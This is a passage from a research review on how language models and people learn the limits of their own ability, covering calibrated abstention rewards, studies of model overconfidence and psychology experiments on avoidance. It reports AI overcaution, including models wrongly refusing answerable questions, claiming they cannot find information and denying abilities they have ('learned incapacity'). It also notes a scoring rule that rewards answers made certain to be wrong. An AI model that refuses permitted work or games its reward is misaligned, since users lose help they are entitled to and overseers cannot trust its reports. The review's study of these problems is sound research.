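For this to work, the model has to earn the most by reporting its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The best-known example is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

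*1 − (Y − c)²*.

Suppose the model's true chance of being correct is 70%. Reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 50% scores 0.75 and reporting 100% scores 0.70. The slope of the expected score is *2(p − c)*, so the score rises until the reported confidence *c* reaches the true chance *p*, then falls. Low confidence does not shrink this slope, so there is no range of confidence in which the model stays silent and stops learning.

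Used alone, this rule can favour wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it reports that chance honestly, but it would score a full point by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for correct answers. They prove that this addition always favours accuracy if its weight is greater than 1, and they used a weight of 2.

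On the same mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, its coverage, the share of questions it would answer at deployment, rose from 47% to about 80%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence estimates fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05. These results are better evidence that coverage recovered than that the models learned their own limits. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the smaller model could have achieved an error of 0.21 by reporting 69% confidence every time. The researchers also used a simple trained classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so they did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

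Other methods also separate the confidence estimate from the answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B produced 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, and a separately trained copy learned to predict which were correct. After both were calibrated, this selector had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original model's own confidence. Averaged over two thresholds, the system with the selector answered 30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers also tried to improve abstention with reinforcement learning, but the results were inconsistent.

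The selector did less well on Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training. It still ranked answers better than the original confidence did, but the system lost points overall and would have scored higher by declining every question. Its threshold relied on probabilities calibrated on trivia questions, and that calibration did not hold for Natural Questions.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train a model to add "sure" or "unsure" to every answer. They reward "sure" when at least five of the model's ten sampled answers agree in meaning, and "unsure" when fewer do. Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake ten times, so they also reward correct answers.

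Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to estimate the model's chance of success while the model is still writing. The system gives up when the estimate falls below a threshold. On difficult mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 got 16% right. When the system gave up on nine problems in ten, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the alternatives they tested.

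Developers can adjust the threshold in such systems without retraining the model. A fixed penalty *λ* doesn't allow this, because each value produces one trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this by training a single model to follow whatever confidence target it receives.

### Knowledge that outlasts the willingness to answer

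The forced answers in Che and colleagues' experiment show that the silent model had kept its skill, but not whether it could still tell which questions it would get right. The model declined almost everything, so its refusals no longer indicated this, and the researchers did not ask it for a separate estimate.

Models that abstained heavily under the fixed rule, but still answered some questions, still showed some self-knowledge. Gao and colleagues trained their Qwen model on Natural Questions, then tested it on three other sets of questions.

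| Questions | Correct before training | Declined after training with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Biomedical | 43.2% | 67.8% |
| Trivia | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Science, multiple choice | 88.0% | 8.2% |

The model declined most where it had been weakest and least where it had been strongest. It was right on 70% of the Natural Questions it answered, compared with 34% before training. Training made it decline much more often, but it could still tell easy questions from hard ones.

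Bottman and Oblomkov looked for knowledge inside models that had collapsed. In their logic task, the models collapsed in the opposite direction, making unchecked claims instead of attempting proofs. A classifier trained on the original model's internal activity could still separate true claims from false ones in the collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. This is knowledge of the task, not of the models' own chances of success.

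These experiments therefore show a loss of willingness to answer much more clearly than a loss of self-knowledge. A model's self-knowledge could still become outdated if it declined every question for a long time. If further training on other material taught the model to solve new problems, it would keep declining them. The scoring rule would then have no answers to grade, so the model could not learn from its scores that it had improved.

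## Measurements of how well language models predict their own success

If a model that declines every task can't find out what it has learned to do, we might expect a model that attempts every task to learn its limits. Most language models are close to the second case, because developers train them on huge numbers of tasks and usually have them attempt every one. If practice were enough, these models should be good at predicting their own success.

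Researchers have asked trained models how likely they are to succeed at a task and compared the answers with the results. These measurements can't isolate the effect of caution during training, because any two models also differ in size, data and much else. They show how well boldly trained models know their limits, but not how well the same models would have known them after more cautious training.

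### Coding tasks and contracts

Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident in an experiment with 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model was warned that failure could have serious consequences, then estimated its chance of solving each task in a single attempt. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that no model could work out the solution before giving its estimate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

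The second experiment offered each model nine of the one-dollar contracts in sequence. The researchers had found 271 tasks that all the models could solve and 193 that none could. From these they built 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract, and an average of 50 cents per contract if it judged perfectly. The model could see its earlier contracts and the outcomes of those it had accepted.

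GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at about the same rate after its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate had fallen to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight gains in AUROC.

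A model can earn more this way because a stricter threshold makes better use of the ranking it already has. The same would be true for robot B, which ranked the gaps perfectly but overestimated its ability.

After eight contracts, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%, although it could complete only half of the tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given these estimates. Each model was somewhat risk-averse and accepted a contract only when its confidence was above a fairly consistent level, so a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. The experiment tested only what a model can learn within one conversation, since the outcomes did not change its parameters.

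In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs, with up to 70 commands for each. After every command, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For most models, these estimates did not improve as they worked, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their estimates became better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, and their estimates ended up separating the two groups less well than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

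### Looking for reasons the work might be wrong

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks and had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success. Before the work began, this copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed change. In one variant of this review, it had to look for bugs before estimating.

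| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

For all three models, the ordinary review was slightly worse at ranking the tasks than the estimate made beforehand, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy piece of code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

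The researchers also asked Claude to estimate its chance of success partway through each task. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so the drop was not a sign of self-knowledge.

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so the instruction didn't help it tell failures from successes. A simple statistical correction fitted to past results calibrated GPT's ordinary estimates far better than the instruction did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and only 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that these two models found some real faults. But with only 100 tasks, the difference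 between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models can do much more, but most still overrate themselves. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. In one task, the model designed an electric aircraft, and a simulator flew it in 34 conditions the model had not seen. Scores ran from 0 for the starting design to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result.

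After each run, the model read the log of its work and forecast its score on the hidden test cases. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The smallest average error was 13 points and the largest, for Gemini 4 Argon, was 40. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but only 55% did.

The forecasts helped identify a model's best attempt at a task, but did not show how good it was. Using them to choose one of eight attempts gave 41% of the improvement that always choosing the best one would have given.

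Most of the error came from assuming that success on familiar cases would carry over to new ones. On tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the models' work scored 18 points higher on the example cases they had been given than on hidden ones, but the models predicted a difference of only 5.5 points. A robot that practises on narrow gaps and then predicts that it will clear wide ones makes the same mistake. In about half of the runs, the model named a risk that its work would not generalise, but its forecasts were just as inflated.

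Cole and colleagues found that telling models to do more checking did not improve their scores. They gave two models another hour on finished work, with or without an instruction to validate every change on the example cases. With the instruction, the models were about seven times as likely to resubmit their work unchanged. The checks covered cases like those the models already had, so they could not reveal failures on different kinds of cases.

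Those forecasts came after the work, whereas *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success beforehand, on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Every model was overconfident, by between 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier set of tasks and 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder set. The models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rate fell. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through web searches were 77% confident on average and succeeded 31% of the time.

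Overconfidence is not universal, though. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. None of the models tested declined to answer.

It is also unclear how much these estimates depend on a model's knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how well three leading models and six smaller ones predicted their own behaviour, such as whether they would flatter a user. The leading models were not detectably better, and their predictions about themselves matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own behaviour. If estimates of ability work the same way, a model that seems to know its limits may instead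 be judging how hard a task is for AI systems in general.

### Models that underrate themselves

A model can also be too pessimistic, especially on tasks it does well. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that three older models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. People show the same pattern, but the models' estimates changed even less with difficulty than people's do. A model that always reported 80% confidence, regardless of difficulty, would be underconfident on tasks it nearly always solves and overconfident on those it seldom solves.

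This may explain a result in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code and then estimate how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points, and estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But on one very difficult program, both models estimated about 70% when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5's estimates may have looked cautious mainly because its scores were usually so high.

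Agents also underestimate their speed. In an early part of the same study, GPT-5.5 predicted that its tasks would take 72 minutes on average, but they took 17.5. People more often expect tasks to take less time than they do.

Some models refuse tasks they can do, or say they can't do them. In *RefusalBench* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly refused more than 60% of answerable questions in one test, although it rarely answered a question it should have refused. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of everyday consumer tasks, found that GPT-6 Astra failed by reporting that it could not find or verify information more often than earlier models did. Neither result shows what the model would have predicted about its own success. A model may refuse because it underestimates its ability, or because training has rewarded refusals in similar situations.

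*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a clearer case of denial. During a long conversation, a model maintained that it could not form certain judgements about its own provider, though it readily analysed other companies in similar ways. The paper calls this "learned incapacity". This case is weak evidence because it concerns one model and one subject, and the model may have been following a policy rather than holding a false belief about its ability.

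An agent can also recognise a problem with a task and still respond wrongly. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that were impossible or unclear, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them but responded correctly in only 26. The experiment tested the agent's knowledge of the tasks rather than of its own ability, but it shows why researchers can't infer what an agent believes from its decision to go ahead.

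The same study used an automated search to try to make the agent more willing to stop. The search changed the instructions and software around the model, but not the model itself. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the agent's success on new, feasible customer-service tasks fell from 19 out of 32 to 9. It handled 8 of the 32 new impossible tasks correctly, no more than before. When the search also rewarded success on feasible tasks, the agent still completed 19 of them and handled 10 of the impossible ones correctly. The agent attempted each task only once, so the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the fall from 19 to 9 is substantial.

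### The same model before and after training

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare a model's forecasts of its own success before and after it is trained to refuse. The closest studies examine post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Post-training often includes some training to refuse, but it also includes many other kinds of training.

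*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. It measured confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of its answer, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if that probability was at least 95%. Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Confident correct answers also rose, from 1,885 to 5,140, but the share of confident answers that were wrong went from about 3% to 26%.

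The chat format in which assistants receive questions caused part of the increase. When the researchers removed this format from three of the models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. A measure based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51, barely above chance, afterwards.

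These are probabilities of answers to trivia questions, not forecasts of success at a task. They also can't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared kinds of further training and found that reinforcement learning slightly reduced calibration error, but only because the model's accuracy had risen towards its inflated confidence. Training on examples of correct answers worked much better, with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 after training on preferences between pairs of answers.

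### Why models overrate themselves

The reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues described is one explanation for models' overconfidence, but it better explains why models attempt tasks they will fail than why they predict success. A model could get the same reward by guessing and admitting that it had a 10% chance of succeeding.

Models may also imitate confident writing. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training texts most affected the confidence that open models stated. Texts that resembled statements of confidence tended to have more influence than texts about the subject of the question in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, but less in the 7-billion-parameter version, so imitation may matter much more in some models than in others.

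*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small group of components inside models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. This fits the idea that models learn a tendency to sound sure that is separate from whatever information they have about their accuracy, but it doesn't show how they learned it.

Models may also be overconfident because they defend work they have already done. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify rather than criticise it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This can't be the whole explanation, because models are also overconfident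 before they start. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own work higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's work higher, and each model overrated both its own work and the other's.

The explanation most relevant to learning by trial is that ordinary training does not connect predictions with outcomes. When a model fails a task, training makes it less likely to repeat that attempt. Training usually doesn't require the model to predict its success, so a model that would have predicted a 99% chance of success gets the same correction as one that would have predicted 10%. Millions of attempts could improve a model's skill while leaving its estimates of that skill almost unchanged.

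*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a remedy by rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matched its eventual results. Similar confidence reports are used to train models to answer questions. In a text-based game about household tasks, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded too rarely for the researchers to judge whether its predictions had improved.

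## Laboratory experiments in which people avoid an option and keep a false belief

Comparisons between finished language models could not isolate the effect of caution. Experiments with people can come closer, because psychologists can have two groups learn the same task and show only one group what would have happened if it had chosen the option it avoided.

Most of these experiments use an approach-avoid design. On each turn a person sees an item, such as a picture of a bean, and either takes it or leaves it. Taking it brings a gain or a loss, which shows whether the item was good. A person who leaves it gains and loses nothing, and doesn't find out whether it was good. Lenders likewise get feedback only on the loans they make, but in these experiments the researchers know the true value of every item, so they can check people's beliefs about the items they avoided.

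Most of these experiments measure beliefs about the world, not about a person's own ability, because eating an imaginary bean takes no skill and practice doesn't change the bean's effect. Someone who avoids a difficult jump misses both practice and evidence about whether they can make it, but a bean game can show only the effect of missing evidence.

### Blaming the wrong feature

In the hot stove models, an agent had to be unlucky before it formed a false belief. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes a similar trap that develops because people pay attention to only some of an item's features.

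Suppose a robot can cross narrow gaps in any weather and wide gaps when the ground is dry, but falls at wide gaps when the ground is wet. It falls once, at a wide gap on wet ground, and concludes that the width caused the fall. From then on it avoids every wide gap. It clears all the narrow ones, as it expected, and never learns that it could cross the wide ones on dry ground. This error isn't due to chance, because the same jump always has the same result.

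In the experiments in *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), losses depended on a combination of two features, but many participants settled on one feature and avoided every item that shared it with the bad ones. When participants also saw the outcomes of the items they had avoided, most considered both features when choosing. Several other changes that the researchers had expected to help did not prevent this mistaken avoidance.

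### What children learn by losing stickers

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) turned the task into a game that four-year-olds could play. Each player saw 16 blocks, four of each type: black spots, white spots, black stripes and white stripes. Players earned one star (or one sticker, for children) for putting a good block on a machine and lost two for a bad one. Only one type was bad. If the bad blocks had white stripes, a player who blamed the colour would also avoid white spots, and one who blamed the pattern would also avoid black stripes.

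In the first study, 10% of 42 adults identified the true rule afterwards, and 69% gave a rule based on a single feature. A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good blocks they tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad (first four turns) | 76% | 28.5% | 6% |
| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

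The youngest children's odds of giving the true rule instead of a single-feature rule were about ten times the adults'. Children and adults made similar predictions about blocks they had not yet tried, but the children often tried the ones they expected to be bad.

This lost players a lot of stickers. Each player started with four. A player who already knew the true rule would finish with 16, one who followed a single-feature rule from the start would finish with 12, and one who put every block on the machine would finish with eight. The youngest children learned the rule but made little use of it, and they finished with barely more than eight.

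The adults were still more cautious than the game justified. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that white spots are good, and that all four blocks of a type are alike. By itself, trying the first block loses half a star on average. But if it is good, the player can also collect a star from each of the other three, which brings the average result of trying it to a gain of one star. Trying the first block is worthwhile whenever the chance that white spots are good is above one in three, and that threshold would be lower in a longer game.

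Liquin and Gopnik then chose which blocks each person saw, instead of letting people choose for themselves. Some people saw all four types, as a typical young child would. Others saw only three, as a typical adult would, and that evidence fitted both the true rule and a simpler one.

| Share who gave the true rule | Saw all four types | Saw three types |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–5 | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

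When children and adults had the same evidence, the researchers could not detect a difference between them. The adults in the earlier studies had learned less mainly because they had tried less. Even among adults who saw every type, more than half failed to give the true rule. Children were not reliably better than adults at applying the rule to similar blocks in a new colour.

### Good beans that people never eat

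In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook used a game called BeanFest to show which kind of false belief survives. In the game, 88 students explored an imaginary world that contained only beans. Half of the beans added ten units of energy and half took away ten. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, but no simple rule separated good from bad, so players had to learn about each group of similar beans separately. They saw 36 beans three times each, then classified beans as good or bad without feedback.

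Participants classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. When they wrongly thought a bean was good, they found out by eating it, but nothing corrected the belief that a good bean was bad, because they avoided eating it.

A second experiment, with 208 participants, tested whether the difference between good and bad beans arose simply because people pay more attention to losses. Half of the participants also saw what each bean they rejected would have done if accepted. The difference disappeared in this group, although these people had just as much reason to dwell on losses. Describing the game in terms of gains rather than losses had no effect.

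However, seeing every outcome did not make people more accurate overall. Their judgements correlated with the beans' true values about equally well in both groups. One-sided feedback mainly changed the kind of mistake people made, leading them to misjudge good beans more often than bad ones.

Encouraging people to take more beans reduced the imbalance in their errors but did not remove it. One experiment used two versions of the game. In the first, good beans gained ten points and bad ones lost two; in the second, good beans gained two and bad ones lost ten. For a single choice, a player should accept a bean if its chance of being good is above 17% in the first version or 83% in the second. People accepted 73% of beans in the first version and 63% in the second, a far smaller change than the one in the thresholds, but enough to make their errors more balanced.

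In the most direct test, researchers gave 75 students a note about round beans with few speckles, supposedly from an earlier player who had done very well. The note described these beans as good or bad, and it was deliberately wrong for some students. Students who wrongly expected good beans ate them, lost energy and soon stopped. By the fourth such bean, they avoided them as often as students who had received a correct warning. Students who wrongly expected bad beans mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 opportunities. A few tried one anyway, and students who ate more of these beans were more likely to classify them correctly at the end.

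### When losses are rare

In BeanFest, people avoided some items completely. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) examines a weaker kind of avoidance, in which people choose between two options and pick one more often than the other.

Participants saw balls drawn from two bags with identical contents, three quarters one colour and one quarter another. A computer made the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and four from the other. Each sample had the same three-to-one mix, yet people tended to associate the bag sampled more often with the more common colour. They learned which colour mattered only after these draws, and then made 84 draws of their own.

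One colour won points in the first experiment, with 300 people, and lost points in the second, with 301 people. The other colour did nothing in both. To make the losses feel real, the researchers first let participants believe that they had earned £5 in a guessing game. The table shows how far apart people thought the two identical bags were, in percentage points.

| Outcomes | Before their own draws | After their own draws |
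|---|---|---|
| Gains on 75% of draws | 10 | 4 |
| Gains on 25% of draws | 13 | 2 |
| Losses on 25% of draws | 9 | 7 |
| Losses on 75% of draws | 14 | 1 |

Only the people who faced rare losses still had a statistically reliable bias at the end. This makes sense because people whose usual bag rarely causes a loss have little reason to try the other one, whereas frequent losses keep people searching. Even so, the rare-loss group drew from the less favoured bag about 34 times on average, so they kept their false belief despite a fair amount of contrary evidence.

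Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that losses preserve false impressions better than gains do, but the evidence for this is weak. The remaining bias was 7 points with rare losses and 4 points with common gains, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the last draw, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in choices between people who faced rare losses and those who faced common ones. The false belief also did no harm here, since the bags were the same.

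### Slow to notice an improvement

If people keep a false belief about an option only because they avoid it and miss its results, showing them those results should correct the belief. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) tested this in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, where 525 people made 100 choices between a safe button and a risky one. The safe button always paid 250 points, and the risky one paid either 500 or nothing. The risky button's chance of paying rose by one percentage point per turn from 1% to 100% for some people and fell from 100% to 1% for others, so the better choice changed halfway through. The table shows how often people picked the better button in the second half.

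| | Risky button improved | Risky button got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the outcome of their own choice | 44% | 67% |
| Saw both outcomes | 52% | 64% |

People who saw only the outcomes of their own choices were slow to notice an improvement, as the hot stove effect predicts. Showing people both buttons' outcomes cut the difference between the two conditions from 23 percentage points to 12. The remaining 12 points can't come from missing information, because these people saw the risky button's outcome on every turn as it improved and still stayed with the safe one.

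Long memories can explain some of the delay. Someone who weighted all past outcomes equally would not rate the improving button above the safe one until about the hundredth turn. Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted several models of learning to the choices and found that people who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better, whichever way the button was changing. But a long memory should delay both groups equally, so it would not explain why people noticed a decline much sooner than an improvement.

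Results from BeanFest suggest the same thing. People tended to call a new bean bad when it was equally similar to a good bean and a bad one, even if they had seen the outcome of every earlier bean.

An agent whose skill is growing is like the people with the improving button. If it failed at a task early on but can now do it, those failures may discourage it from attempting the task for a long time, even if somebody shows it that it would now succeed.

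### Learning from other people

Other people can supply some of the evidence that a cautious person lacks. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) point out in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that a description lets people learn about a harm without suffering it. But the planted notes in BeanFest show that a false warning can lead people to avoid an option as effectively as a bad experience can, and those who believe the warning then have no occasion to discover the error.

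People can also benefit from seeing what others choose, even if they never see the results. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied choices between safe and risky options, where in most versions a risky option paid more on average. This benefit is more surprising because most people in a group may already have given up on the risky option, so copying them could make things worse.

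Suppose that after a bad result a person would go back to the risky option only 5% of the time, and that 40% of the group is currently choosing it. If the person gives a quarter of the weight to what others are doing, the chance of going back rises to about 14% (three quarters of 5% plus one quarter of 40%). That is almost three times as high, even though most of the group prefers the safe option. Some of the extra trials go well and change the person's mind, which makes the risky option more popular and encourages others to try it again.

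In experiments with 585 people, 400 of them in groups of two to eight, those who relied more on others' choices took the worthwhile risks more often. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred how much each person copied others by fitting a model to that person's choices. The effect was also modest, as others' choices had a weight of only about 10% in people's decisions, and in most cases the majority did not switch to the better option.

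In the model, copying can also lead the whole group to settle on the worse option, because people who copy too heavily stop using their own experience. When the risky option was worse on average, copying still drew some people towards it. A person who sees only other people's choices can't tell whether the group has found a good risk or is making a mistake.

### Avoidance and safety behaviours in anxiety

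Clinical psychologists have long thought that avoidance keeps anxiety going. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) discusses a patient, called Susie, who stayed out of coffee shops because she thought everyone there dressed well and people would mock her clothes. Susie felt that she could "never dress right", which is closer to a belief about oneself than anything in the bean game. As long as she stayed away, she could not get evidence against these beliefs.

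In another experiment they describe, rodents received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, gave the animals a way to jump to safety. The animals quickly learned to jump and kept doing so, although there was no longer anything to escape. It took about 270 trials before they usually stayed past the point when the shock used to come.

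A treatment called exposure with response prevention removes this obstacle. Patients gradually enter the situation they fear without doing what they normally do to protect themselves. In a simulation of the rodent experiment, blocking the escape route let the animal learn that the shocks had stopped. The treatment only had to reduce the fear enough for the animal to start staying by choice, after which ordinary experience removed the remaining fear.

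Safety behaviours are the things people do to protect themselves once they are in the feared situation. They can preserve a fear even in someone who no longer avoids the situation. Let *p* be Susie's belief that coffee shops are safe for her, and *q* the chance that a visit would pass without ridicule even if they were not. By Bayes' rule, her belief after an uneventful visit is

*p/(p + q(1 − p))*.

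If *p* is 20% and *q* is 50%, one uneventful visit raises her belief to 33%, a second to 50% and a third to 67%. But if she wears a long coat and is certain it hides her clothes, she expects no ridicule either way, so *q* is 100% and her belief stays at 20% however often she goes.

Therapists disagree about whether patients must give up all such behaviours from the start. Some say they must, arguing that a patient will credit the coat for every good outcome. Others would allow limited safety behaviours, especially early on, because some patients will not enter the situation without them. Judging by the formula, the answer depends on how much protection the patient thinks she is getting. If she thinks that sitting in a corner cuts the risk of ridicule from 50% to 40%, she learns as much from about four visits as from three unprotected ones. If she thinks that the coat cuts it to 10%, she needs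 about 20 visits to learn the same amount. A small comfort is therefore well worth allowing if she would not go without it, but the coat is worth allowing only if it leads her to go far more often.

Susie began by collecting evidence against her belief without taking the risk she feared. She stood out of sight outside a coffee shop for an hour and wrote down what people were wearing as they went in. Most had dressed casually, and this gave her the courage to start going in herself.

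Moutoussis and colleagues doubt that avoidance can be the whole explanation of anxiety. The rodents' avoidance eventually faded because they sometimes jumped late and nothing happened. People who are becoming anxious also sometimes fail to protect themselves and come to no harm. By Bayes' rule, each of these occasions should weaken the fear a little, so avoidance can slow the correction of a fear but can't explain why some fears grow.

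They suggest that some people treat a harmless outcome as a narrow escape, much as a gambler who needs a six may feel that a five was close. If a friend took Susie to a coffee shop and she felt anxious there, she might conclude that she had almost come to harm, not that the place was safer than she had thought. If they are right, someone who interprets visits this way could go to a coffee shop every day and become more afraid. They propose experiments to test this hypothesis.

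## Studies of how people learn the limits of their own skill and body

A driver who thinks she can stop in time on ice is relying on a belief about her own skill, unlike a player in the bean game. To find out whether she knows her limits, researchers have to measure both the belief and the skill.

### Drivers trained to make mistakes

In *Learning from errors in a driving simulation* (Ivancic and Hesketh, 2000), some people practised on simulated drives designed to provoke errors, and others practised on drives that were not. The first group then did better on test drives that resembled the training and handled an unfamiliar situation more effectively. They also finished training less confident in their driving skill.

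In a second experiment, people watched a video of somebody else driving. There was weak evidence that those who saw the driver make errors did better on similar tests than those who saw faultless driving, but they did no better in an unfamiliar situation. Watching errors also did not change their confidence. This may be because a viewer can blame a crash on the driver in the video, and it is harder to blame someone else when you are driving.

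Lower confidence is not always more accurate. Suppose drivers who practised without errors expect to avoid nine hazards in ten but avoid only six, while error-trained drivers expect to avoid eight and avoid seven. The error-trained drivers then overestimate themselves by 10 percentage points instead of 30. But if the first group had correctly expected to avoid six, and the error-trained drivers had expected to avoid five and avoided seven, the error-trained drivers would be less accurate, because they would underrate themselves by 20 points. The first case seems more likely for young drivers, who often overrate their skill, but we can't tell from a drop in confidence alone which case applies.

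Training with crashes can also raise confidence. Park, Allen and Rosenthal studied 316 students in 15 driver-education classes at a New Jersey high school (*Novice Driver Simulation Training Potential for Improving Hazard Perception and Self-Confidence*). Students in nine of the classes also drove for about 75 minutes in simulated scenarios with repeated collision hazards. By the end of the semester, these students avoided more collisions than the others and were more confident.

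The two results may be compatible. Ivancic and Hesketh compared practice with errors to practice without them, whereas Park and colleagues compared practice with errors to no simulator training. Practice could raise confidence even if errors make the increase smaller. Park and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trained boys were overestimating their skill, but these boys, unlike the untrained boys, did become less tolerant of speeding. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups rather than individual students, and their company makes the simulator.

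### Practising with too little grip

*On the way to pole position* (de Groot and de Winter, 2011) describes an experiment in a racing simulator at Delft University of Technology, where the researchers made errors more or less likely by changing the car's tyres. They randomly assigned 45 male students to practise for 40 minutes in a Formula 3 car with 66%, 100% or 150% of normal grip. The low-grip drivers spoiled more practice laps than the high-grip drivers, mostly by hitting the wall or leaving the track. The researchers expected the low-grip drivers to learn the limit of grip from these errors, and so to be the fastest once everybody had normal tyres.

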